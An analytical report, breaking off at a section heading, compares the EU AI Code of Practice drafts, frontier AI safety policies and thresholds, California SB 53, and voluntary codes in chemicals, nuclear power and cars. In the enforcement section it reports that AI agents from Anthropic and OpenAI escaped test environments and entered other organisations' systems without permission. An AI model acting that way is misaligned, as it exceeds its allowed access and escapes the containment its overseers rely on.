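The third draft replaced several KPIs with explanations that companies had to give in the Model Report, which each company writes for the AI Office about each model with systemic risk. Instead of showing that 80% of its most important tests were state of the art, a larger company had to explain why every test was state of the art and how valid and reproducible it was. The target for elicitation hours became a description of the elicitation done for each test, and the target for exploratory research became an account of what that research had found.

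The advantage of a written report is that an expert can judge from it how well a company drew out its model's abilities, which a count of hours would not show. But reading a report takes far longer than checking a percentage, and two descriptions are hard to compare. The AI Office also needs staff who know enough to notice what a report leaves out. Outsiders see less than the AI Office does, because the third draft required companies to publish their reports, or summaries of them, only where this was necessary to assess or reduce risk.

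The same draft also removed the December text's request that companies define their risk tiers, where possible, on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The chairs deleted the phrase because it contradicted companies' freedom to define tiers in their own way. This may have been a greater loss than the KPIs, because with a common scale the AI Office could have seen when one company tolerated a risk that another refused to take, even if neither had published any percentages.

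Under the March draft, companies would still make their best efforts to express the main risks as "systemic risk indicators", figures that show how close a model is to one of the company's own risk tiers. Each company would choose its own indicators, so they couldn't be used to compare companies.

### What is still measurable in the final code

The final *Code of Practice* (2025) is dated 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. Its safety and security chapter has ten commitments, down from sixteen in March, and no performance indicators. The measurable terms that remain are mostly dates.

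| Subject | What the final chapter requires | How exact it is |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | A first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm; then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the end of the incident | Exact, though the clock starts only when the company learns that its model was involved |
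| Model Report | Delivery to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases; usually an update every six months for a company's most capable models | Exact about timing, open about quality |
| Frontier safety policy | An assessment at least every 12 months | Exact about timing, open about quality |
| External evaluation | Tests by independent outsiders, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find a qualified evaluator | Yes or no, with two exceptions that need judgement |
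| Security goal | A statement of which attackers the company's defences should stop, including insiders and outside groups that no state backs | The company writes the goal |

The incident deadlines are almost unchanged from the March draft. Like KPIs, they are numerical and identical for every signatory, but they are much harder to game than a percentage. A signatory could most easily get around them by being slow to conclude that its model was involved, or by deciding that the incident wasn't serious.

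Two exceptions loosen the rule on external evaluation. A company may skip outside testing if it judges its model to be similar in safety to an earlier one, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception made sense in early 2025, when companies were complaining that there were too few evaluators, and it should become harder to use as more evaluators enter the market.

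The security goal lost the most precision between March and July. Until then the drafts had used a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, that grades how well a developer protects its model weights. The third draft required at least level 3, which it described as protection against well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state, including insiders. Companies that foresaw attacks by more capable opponents were to work towards level 4. The level 3 minimum was the closest the code came to a common outcome target, because it specified what the defences must withstand and left the methods to the company. In the final chapter, companies define the goal themselves. They must still consider similar attackers, so the difference may be small in practice, but auditors can no longer check whether every signatory has reached level 3.

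### Who signed, and who enforces it

The Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and a number of smaller companies had signed all three chapters, while xAI had signed only the one on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. The signatories belong to a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. The taskforce could in principle agree on common ways to count things, but these would lack the legal weight of a KPI in the code.

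The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines are for breaking the Act, not the code, but the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets them.

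The AI Office can check deadlines without performance indicators. If a Model Report arrives a month after the model's release, the breach is obvious. The office can also compare what a company did with the commitments in its own frontier safety policy, which works better the more specific the policy is. Beyond that, it has to rely on the Act, which requires companies to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" and to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". To show that a company's protection is inadequate, the Commission must build an argument from technical evidence in each case and be ready to defend it in court.

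A missed KPI would have made that argument easier to start, but the Commission would still have had to show that the shortfall mattered. All three drafts state that following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, and the second adds that the absence of a KPI doesn't excuse a company from dealing with a risk.

The first real test may come soon. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of December, according to a Bloomberg story of 4 December 2026 that Reuters summarised. Both companies had disclosed the incidents mentioned earlier, in which AI agents escaped from test environments.

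The Commission could start with the incident deadlines and ask when each company learned what its agents had done and when it told the AI Office. A company might reply that the episode was not a "serious incident". The Act limits that term to events that lead to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It would be harder to judge whether the test environments were secure enough, because the code sets no numerical standard for that. There is also a dispute about whether the law applies. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

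The deleted KPIs would have been little help here. The closest was the one on access points to model weights, but that concerns theft of the weights, and these agents broke into other organisations' systems. A more useful indicator would be the number of times a company's models entered a system without permission, with a common definition of what counts. Companies can evidently produce such a figure, since Anthropic reported four cases. Publishing it might discourage a company from searching thoroughly for further cases, so the AI Office would need a way to check each company's search.

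Indicators could still be added to a later version of the code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the code at least every two years, so by the summer of 2027, and may issue guidance on it in the meantime. Article 56 still allows KPIs, as it did in 2024. The drafters of a new version could also use real Model Reports, which the first drafters didn't have, to learn what companies are able to count in the same way.

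## How do companies turn a common promise into their own thresholds?

The Seoul signatories all promised to set thresholds for severe risk, and each then wrote its own. Nobody has to approve these thresholds. A company chooses which dangers to cover, how capable a model must be before a danger counts as serious, which tests to run, and what to do if the model does well on them.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frontier safety policies of the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. It comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and has some stake in these policies, having come up with the idea in 2023. All twelve policies describe safeguards on the use of a model, some form of oversight and a procedure for updates. Only nine contain capability thresholds, and METR lists none for Naver, Cohere or Nvidia. Eight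 set conditions for halting development, and seven promise tests that try to draw out everything a model can do.

### From a threat to a decision

Most policies start by describing how somebody could use a model to cause mass harm. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) split the attacker's work into planning, getting around controls on supplies, obtaining materials and carrying out laboratory methods. An attacker who fails at one of these steps probably fails altogether, so a company can concentrate its safeguards on the hardest steps.

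The company then sets a capability threshold for each threat. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its main thresholds as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to open a path to severe harm.

Companies can't test the threshold directly, since that would mean helping somebody build a weapon, so they use substitutes such as written questions about virology or exercises in finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes scores, fixed in advance, that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. A low score can help rule that out, but a high one only leads to further tests, such as having human experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Google also sets "alert thresholds", which a model should reach before the real one.

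If a model has reached the threshold, the policy calls for safeguards, and someone must decide whether they are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the leadership. Google's document refers only to "the appropriate governance function". The last step is review. Google reconsiders its framework at least once a year. Anthropic hires an outsider about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

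OpenAI went through most of these steps in public in the summer of 2026. Its policy has a "Critical" threshold for hacking, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Less than four weeks later, it released the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra had reached the Critical level and describes stronger protections against misuse.

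The threshold led OpenAI to change its security and stop some work. But OpenAI had not published a figure for how strong the new protections had to be, so outsiders could not check whether Astra's were strong enough for release.

### One risk in four policies

The policies of all four companies below cover biological weapons, so they are fairly easy to compare on this subject. The table uses each company's latest policy text. Anthropic's row comes from the 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and xAI's row comes from its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated 30 June.

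| Company | When the policy calls for more safeguards | Numbers | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. A second threshold covers novel weapons. | No test score. Footnotes to the second threshold mention a team with millions of dollars and a pool of perhaps hundreds of specialists. | Filters at least as robust as the company's first "Constitutional Classifiers", checks on users exempt from them, and security controls |
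| OpenAI | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. A higher tier covers novel threats and fully automated production. | No test score. The comparison is with tools available in 2021. | Whatever brings the remaining risk to "acceptable levels" |
| Google DeepMind | The model "provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", adding expected harm "at severe scale". A lower level covers significant harm. | No test score. | Security "level 2+", and a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable |
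| xAI | A user's prompts "demonstrate intent" to develop or use such weapons. The document refers to risk tiers but doesn't describe them. | None | Refusal training, standing instructions to the model, and filters |

Anthropic and OpenAI use nearly the same threshold, which a model crosses if it lets someone with basic training make a known weapon. Google's threshold is less clear because the company doesn't explain what its "reference scenarios" are. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a GovAI researcher, also points out that the document doesn't explain how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm, although that is the only real difference between Google's two biological levels. xAI's trigger depends on what the user asks for rather than what the model can do.

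Whether a model crosses a threshold depends partly on the baseline for comparison. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools of 2021, and Google compares it with a world that has no generative AI. If the baseline moved forward every year, each new model might look like a small step beyond the last and never cross the threshold. But Google also allows comparison with current models when it decides whether to release its own. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weak safeguards, Google may take that as evidence that its own release adds little risk. Every company could reason this way while the total risk rose.

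The wording also leaves room for doubt in practice. Anthropic (2026) admits that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing the tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

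Anthropic does use numbers for a different risk, AI that automates AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic explains in a footnote that if progress normally amounted to a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would mean a gain of about 81-fold. But the numbers haven't made the threshold easy to apply. Anthropic redefined it in February 2026 and revised it in April and again in July, conceding that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

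### The limits that xAI dropped

Until 2026 xAI was the exception among the four, because it published numerical limits. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August of that year, already promised "quantitative thresholds", and the December version set two conditions for releasing a model:

- The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI had developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio.
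- It had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark that compares a model's neutral answers with those it gives under pressure to lie.

xAI planned to add more such limits. The framework of June 2026 has neither of them and no new ones. It also no longer names the benchmarks that xAI uses, and the company writes only that it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks". The document doesn't explain the change. (Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade and Anthropic the highest.)

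The limits were not especially strict. If each rewording of a forbidden question had an independent 1-in-20 chance of getting an answer, which the first limit would roughly allow, a user would have better than even odds after 14 attempts. A model could pass the second limit while lying in 49 of 100 cases. But outsiders could compare a published result with a published limit, which they could not do with the June text. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* did so. It reported that a week after the August framework came out, xAI announced the release of a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, above the second limit. xAI replied in effect that a coding tool with weaker dangerous abilities than its main model posed little risk. This may well have been right, but the framework had no exception for coding tools.

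### Matching a safeguard to a danger

xAI's first limit had a deeper problem, which is that it measured the safeguard without regard to the danger behind it. A weak model that answers every question about pathogens may be harmless, while a very capable one that answers 1 in 20 may not be.

Siméon Campos and colleagues, in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), proposed a method taken from risk management in other industries. A company would first decide how much risk it would tolerate, then set thresholds for two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a hacking benchmark. A key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of attacks that a filter stops. The thresholds would be paired, so that if the risk indicator reaches one value, the control indicator must reach another that keeps the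 remaining risk within the company's tolerance.

In the simplest case, the remaining risk is the harm an unprotected model would cause multiplied by the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. To keep that risk the same, a model that is twice as dangerous needs safeguards that let through half as many attempts.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies, though METR does not endorse it as sufficient. It includes an example threshold, which a model reaches when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must protect the weights to level 3 on RAND's security scale. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities.

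In an invented example, a company has 60 challenges of this length, so the threshold is 30 solved. In March an early version of its model solves 24, or 40%. With only 60 challenges, luck could shift the score by about 12 percentage points either way, so the true rate might already be slightly above 50%. A careful company would start the security work at this point, particularly since the template requires level 3 before the model reaches the threshold. In June a later version solves 33, or 55%, and the company treats the threshold as crossed.

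The control indicators now apply. For security, the company has promised that an outside team will fail to copy the model's weights in four consecutive attempts, and the team fails all four times. For misuse, it has promised that customers it hasn't checked will get harmful answers to no more than 10 of 1,000 attack requests, but they get 28. The company has met only one of its two conditions, so it can't release the model. It retrains the filter and repeats the test with new requests. This time there are 7 harmful answers, so the company can release the model.

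The company still chose both thresholds and might have chosen badly, and the 1,000 requests might not resemble a real attacker's. But everyone knew in March what conditions had to be met before release. The four policies in the table have something like the first half of this arrangement, but they describe the second half mostly with adjectives. Anthropic comes closest to a control indicator because its policy requires a new filter to be at least as robust as an older one, and researchers could in principle test one against the other. Google's security level is another partial case.

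### How companies have rewritten their promises

A company can also change its thresholds at any time. Anthropic has been the most open about its changes, because its policy includes a record of every version since September 2023.

Some early changes removed numerical rules. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped a rule that it would spend 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities, and another that it would keep a sixfold safety buffer below each threshold. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. The company said that fixed methods went out of date and that frequent tests took time away from better ones. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards, it narrowed the accompanying security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. It argued that the main danger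 came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. The argument is reasonable, but the timing looks a bit suspicious, since Anthropic had to meet the standard that same month.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a commitment that many people had read as a promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready. The introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 removed that commitment.

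| Subject | Before February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied whenever safeguards fell short | Promised in two situations: Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close competitors have strong safeguards |
| Protection of weights against states | A company commitment for later models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Successive levels, the later ones mostly undefined | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and does not treat as hard commitments |
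| Public account of risk | Mainly reports on individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months, including some models in internal use |

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than expected. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so crossing a threshold did not lead governments to act as the company had hoped. Third, no single company could provide some of the later safeguards, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, which RAND considers impossible at present. All three reflected a worry that if Anthropic stopped and its competitors didn't, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

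Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the original idea in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he recalls that one aim was to make developers work urgently on safeguards, because a company could not train a model until they were in place. Anthropic believes this worked for the ASL-3 safeguards, which it developed to comply with its own policy. It now hopes that public goals will create similar pressure, though they probably create less, because a company that misses one suffers some embarrassment but doesn't have to delay a model.

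In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the AI policy institute GovAI think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse, and they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

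Williams and Freund also point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have been very expensive. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not have kept.

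This seems right but incomplete. The case for dropping the promise depends on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than with Anthropic pausing, and a company has strong commercial reasons to believe that about itself. The two remaining pauses are also unlikely to happen soon, because one requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and the other requires strong evidence about the safeguards of every competitor that has one or will soon.

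Other companies' policy revisions have drawn less attention. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the risk of large-scale manipulation by a model from its framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would handle this risk through usage rules and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found that reasoning unconvincing. Google strengthened its policy in April 2026 by adding lower thresholds to catch some risks earlier and raising its security standard for dangerous models to cover threats from insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

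### How self-written policies acquire legal force

The EU code and California's Senate Bill 53 both require thresholds but let each company set its own. Under Measure 4.1 of the EU code, which METR quotes, a company must define risk tiers that "are measurable" and are based on what the model can do, and at least one tier must be one the current model has not reached. The company also writes its own risk acceptance criteria, the conditions under which it will judge a risk acceptable, and goes ahead with a model only if it meets them. The AI Office can hold the company to these criteria.

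The AI Office could also object that a tier isn't measurable. The published texts would support this objection, since OpenAI's biological tiers are qualitative descriptions and xAI's document contains no tiers. But OpenAI calls its document a public summary of the framework it maintains for the EU, so the AI Office may have seen a more exact version.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. These companies must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they define and assess their thresholds. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't set how capable a model may be or how strong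 the safeguards must be, so whether a company can be fined for departing from its framework depends on what it chose to write there.

This gives companies an incentive to write less into their frameworks. xAI dated its last framework with numerical limits two days before SB 53 took effect, and presented it as compliant with the law. From January, a model that answered 1 in 10 restricted questions could have exposed the company to a fine. By the end of June, xAI had removed the limit. There is no evidence that it did so to avoid fines, but a lawyer would have recommended removing it. SB 53 does require a company that makes a material change to publish its justification within 30 days, so outsiders can at least ask for that.

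Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises in a separate document. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its California framework and its public summary for the EU. Its *Preparedness Framework* remains the company's own policy and may go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also uses a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties. California probably can't fine a company for breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary document, although the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might apply. Google has so far kept everything in one document.

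The law has also broadened some companies' policies. The EU code treats harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, and OpenAI's governance framework now has a section on it, about a year after OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework. The section sets no risk tiers, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory".

### Should companies write the terms they are judged by?

One obvious objection is that companies design the tests they are judged by. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office enforces definitions it has little power over, and that many of the choices behind them only look technical. In her best example, OpenAI tested Astra's capabilities and counted its refusal to do a dangerous task as a success, assuming that the model could do the task but wouldn't. This is the cautious choice, and Martino Lena considers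 it defensible. But another company could count refusals as failures and report a much safer-looking model, and the code wouldn't prohibit this.

The case for flexibility comes from a group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, start from a dilemma. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 deals with this by trusting companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own practices and publish the evidence, while public bodies check what they claim. The evidence can then inform stricter laws. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and one of the advisers OpenAI, as the report discloses.)

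Anthropic's record supports part of this argument. If a 2023 law had fixed the company's original thresholds and test methods, several rules that Anthropic now considers mistaken would still be in force. But the argument depends on verification as well as trust, and so far there has been much more trust. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, and the Carnegie group writes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. An official who wants to know whether a model has crossed a biological threshold still depends largely on the company's tests and on its interpretation of words like "significantly".

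The two positions are also closer than they sound, because Martino Lena doesn't want regulators to set the thresholds either. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life at which a company has to make this kind of judgement, and that every company record what it decided at each point and why. Companies could still choose lenient thresholds, but those choices would be much easier to notice and challenge. The Office could see at once, for example, that one company counts refusals as successes and another doesn't.

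## What happened when other industries used process rules or numerical targets?

Chemical makers, nuclear operators, car companies and social networks all signed voluntary codes before AI developers did. Some promised to follow procedures, and others promised to meet numerical targets. Legal scholars have a theory of when each kind of rule should succeed, and these cases partly support it.

### Matching the rule to the problem

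*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work they target. A technology rule tells the company what to do, such as fit a particular filter to a chimney. A performance rule limits what comes out of the chimney and lets the company choose how to comply. A management rule applies at the planning stage. It requires the company to study its own hazards, write procedures to control them and usually keep records showing that it followed those procedures. A management rule is roughly a legally binding process commitment, and a performance rule is a legally binding outcome target.

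If governments could find and enforce the best rule at no cost, any of the three would work equally well. In practice, the choice depends on the cost of measuring the result society cares about and the cost of finding a method that suits every company. The second cost is low when companies work in similar ways and their technology is stable.

| | Results are cheap to measure | Results are hard to measure |
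|---|---|---|
| Companies are alike and technology is stable | Performance or technology rule | Technology rule |
| Companies differ, or technology keeps changing | Performance rule | Management rule |

The argument for the bottom right corner is that companies know their own risks better than any inspector could. But they may have little reason to use that knowledge for the public's benefit, or to reveal it. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a company's expertise is most valuable for finding hidden hazards, which are also the easiest for it to conceal. An official who can't measure results may also struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one.

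American meat inspectors used to poke and sniff carcasses, which doesn't detect bacteria, and laboratory results could arrive after the meat had been shipped. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore required each plant to identify the points in its process where it could control contamination, set a limit at each point and record whether the limit was met. *Salmonella* then became between 10% and 60% less common, depending on the product. But when the department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Another agency inspected fish processors about once a year. In about half of those visits, the production line chosen for inspection was idle, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.

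So the food seems to have become safer even though most of the plans that inspectors studied closely were defective. Mediocre planning may be better than none, but Coglianese and Lazer warn that before-and-after figures don't rule out other causes. Massachusetts, for example, attributed part of an 87% fall in toxic emissions to a law that required companies to plan to use fewer toxic chemicals. But many other New England states also did better than the national average without a comparable law.

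### How performance rules go wrong

Coglianese (2017) argues in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that the case for performance rules, which economists and officials had long praised, is still largely theoretical. He also argues that the rules vary too much for anyone to assume they all work alike. They differ in whether they measure the real goal or a distant substitute, and in who has to prove compliance.

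*On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) lists four problems: legal conflict, fraud and gaming, "teaching to the test", and tunnel vision. Medicine bottles are an example of tunnel vision. American regulators required containers that children couldn't open, and manufacturers met the standard with caps that many adults couldn't open either. Some adults then left their aspirin bottles open, which made poisoning more likely. Regulators took years to add a test with adults.

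In the 1990s, manufacturers of heavy diesel truck engines gamed American emissions limits by programming the engines to meet them at the speeds and loads used in the official test. On the open road, the engines switched to a mode that saved fuel and polluted more. According to Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, the excess came to more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides and may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million after the government sued them in 1998. Volkswagen later used the same trick in its cars for nearly seven years before anyone caught it, although the regulator already knew about the truck engines.

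### Responsible Care: procedures without inspectors

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public approval of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% over the decade, and in 1989 its main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but no common targets. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but saving office paper could have counted. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but had never done so.

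The best-known test of the programme is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000. It was possible only because American law requires factories above a certain size to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not their owners have joined a voluntary programme. King and Lenox used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies, and weighted the chemicals by toxicity. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally emit. They scored each factory by the gap between its actual emissions and this estimate, so large plants weren't penalised for their size.

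The companies that joined were already dirtier than similar companies that didn't, and in the main models they improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter model, which in effect compares each company with itself before and after it joined or left, showed no significant difference. This is a weak test because few companies changed status. Still, none of the models showed that the programme helped its members.

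Meanwhile, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, and the pace of improvement rose after 1990. The faster pace came from non-members, although the association could have presented the industry-wide figures as a success. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have contributed by drawing public attention to companies outside it.

Their explanation is that a badge without inspections attracts companies with something to hide and then relieves the pressure on them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, also cites free riding, since the whole industry often suffers from one company's failure. But their study's models explained little of the variation between companies, and members may have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully. The study also measured only emissions, so it would have missed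 better preparation for accidents, which two of the codes covered.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 disaster, cites a more favorable analysis of Responsible Care that describes executives of leading firms pressuring laggards at industry meetings. Any such pressure in the program's first six years had no visible effect in the emissions data.

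*Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that the association later replaced the codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), King says a federal report credited the study with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. Responsible Care still consisted mainly of procedures, but companies no longer did all the checking themselves.

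### INPO: inspections, with numbers in support

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Members promise to meet standards above the legal minimum, and INPO sends inspectors to check whether they do.

According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025), each plant has a review about every two years. A full peer review has usually involved 18 to 25 experts, who watch how operators handle simulated emergencies, among other things. INPO gives the plant a score from 1 to 5 and reports to the company's chief executive. The inspectors know the work, partly because utilities lend INPO their own staff for 18 to 24 months.

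INPO doesn't publish the scores, believing that people speak more frankly in private. But the industry's insurer sees the reports, and the results affect premiums. INPO can also take its complaint to the company's board and, if that fails, suspend the company's membership. If it learns that a company has broken federal rules, it must make sure that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds out. King and Lenox mention two cases in which INPO gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant. One case ended in an order to shut the plant down.

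INPO began inspections before it had numerical indicators or targets. The utilities started to define common indicators in 1980 and agreed on a set by 1985. As a compromise, each utility then chose its own goals for 1990. One indicator was the number of scrams, or rapid emergency shutdowns of a reactor. Automatic scrams per reactor fell by a factor of 3.5 between 1980 and 1988.

Despite this apparent success, INPO was worried about how the NRC used the figure. In September 1989 it complained that 37 of 61 recent NRC assessments mentioned automatic scrams, and that many of them implied the plant should have fewer. A scram costs money and looks bad in the statistics, but it is a main defence against damage to the reactor core. An operator who has heard for years that scrams are failures may hesitate when one is necessary, and INPO refused to publish figures on manual scrams for this reason.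 It knew of several recent cases in which operators had been slow to shut a reactor down, though it couldn't trace the delays to pressure from the NRC.

Taylor (1989), in *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*, told the NRC's commissioners that their staff disagreed with INPO and saw no widespread misuse, but still planned to issue clearer guidance. INPO's letter isn't neutral evidence, because INPO had an interest in keeping the regulator away from its indicators. But INPO took sensible precautions of its own. It discussed the numbers mainly with senior executives instead of control room staff, and it based its judgement of a plant on visits, because an indicator can lag behind actual performance by months or years.

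INPO now has numerical targets for the industry as a whole. One is to halve, by 2030, the number of "consequential events", which are possible precursors of something worse. In January 2025 INPO wrote that this was "proving to be challenging". A year later its executive vice president, Jeff Place, said in an interview that the industry had beaten its annual targets every year (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Both statements may be true, but outsiders can't easily check because most of the data is private. Another target is to raise the share of plants in the category that needs the least attention from just under 70% to 90% by 2030. INPO decides which plants belong in that category, so it could get closer to the target by becoming more lenient.

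People in the industry usually regard INPO as a success, and they are probably right, but every operator is a member, so there are no non-members to compare them with. In that respect, the evidence for INPO is weaker than the evidence against the early Responsible Care program. Even the trade association's report, NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, divides the credit among INPO, the utilities and the NRC.

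### The carmakers' 140 grams

The European carmakers' agreement was close to an ideal numerical code on paper. In 1998 their association promised the European Commission that the new cars its members sold in the EU would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. The Japanese and Korean associations made the same promise for 2009. Governments already tested every new model and registered every car, so the Commission could track progress each year without relying on the companies' own reports.

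The European companies met an interim goal for 2003, when their cars averaged about 163 grams. Progress then slowed, and the industry missed the target by a wide margin. New cars sold in the EU averaged about 154 grams in 2008.

The target was clear, but no single company was responsible for meeting it, because the association had promised an average for all its members without saying how much each would contribute. A company that sold heavy, profitable cars could hope that makers of small ones would bring the average down. If they missed the target, the main consequence would be a law that applied to all of them.

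The Commission announced in 2007 that it would legislate, and the EU adopted a regulation in 2009. The regulation set a target average of 130 grams for 2015 and gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars. A company that missed its target would pay up to €95 per excess gram for every car it sold. The industry's average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early.

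However, much of this improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars emitted just under 10% more on the road than in the official test in 2001, and about 40% more in 2015. Average emissions in the test fell by about 30% over the same period, so emissions on the road probably fell by only about a tenth. By giving companies a much stronger reason to meet the target, the law also gave them a stronger reason to exploit the test.

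### Hate speech within 24 hours

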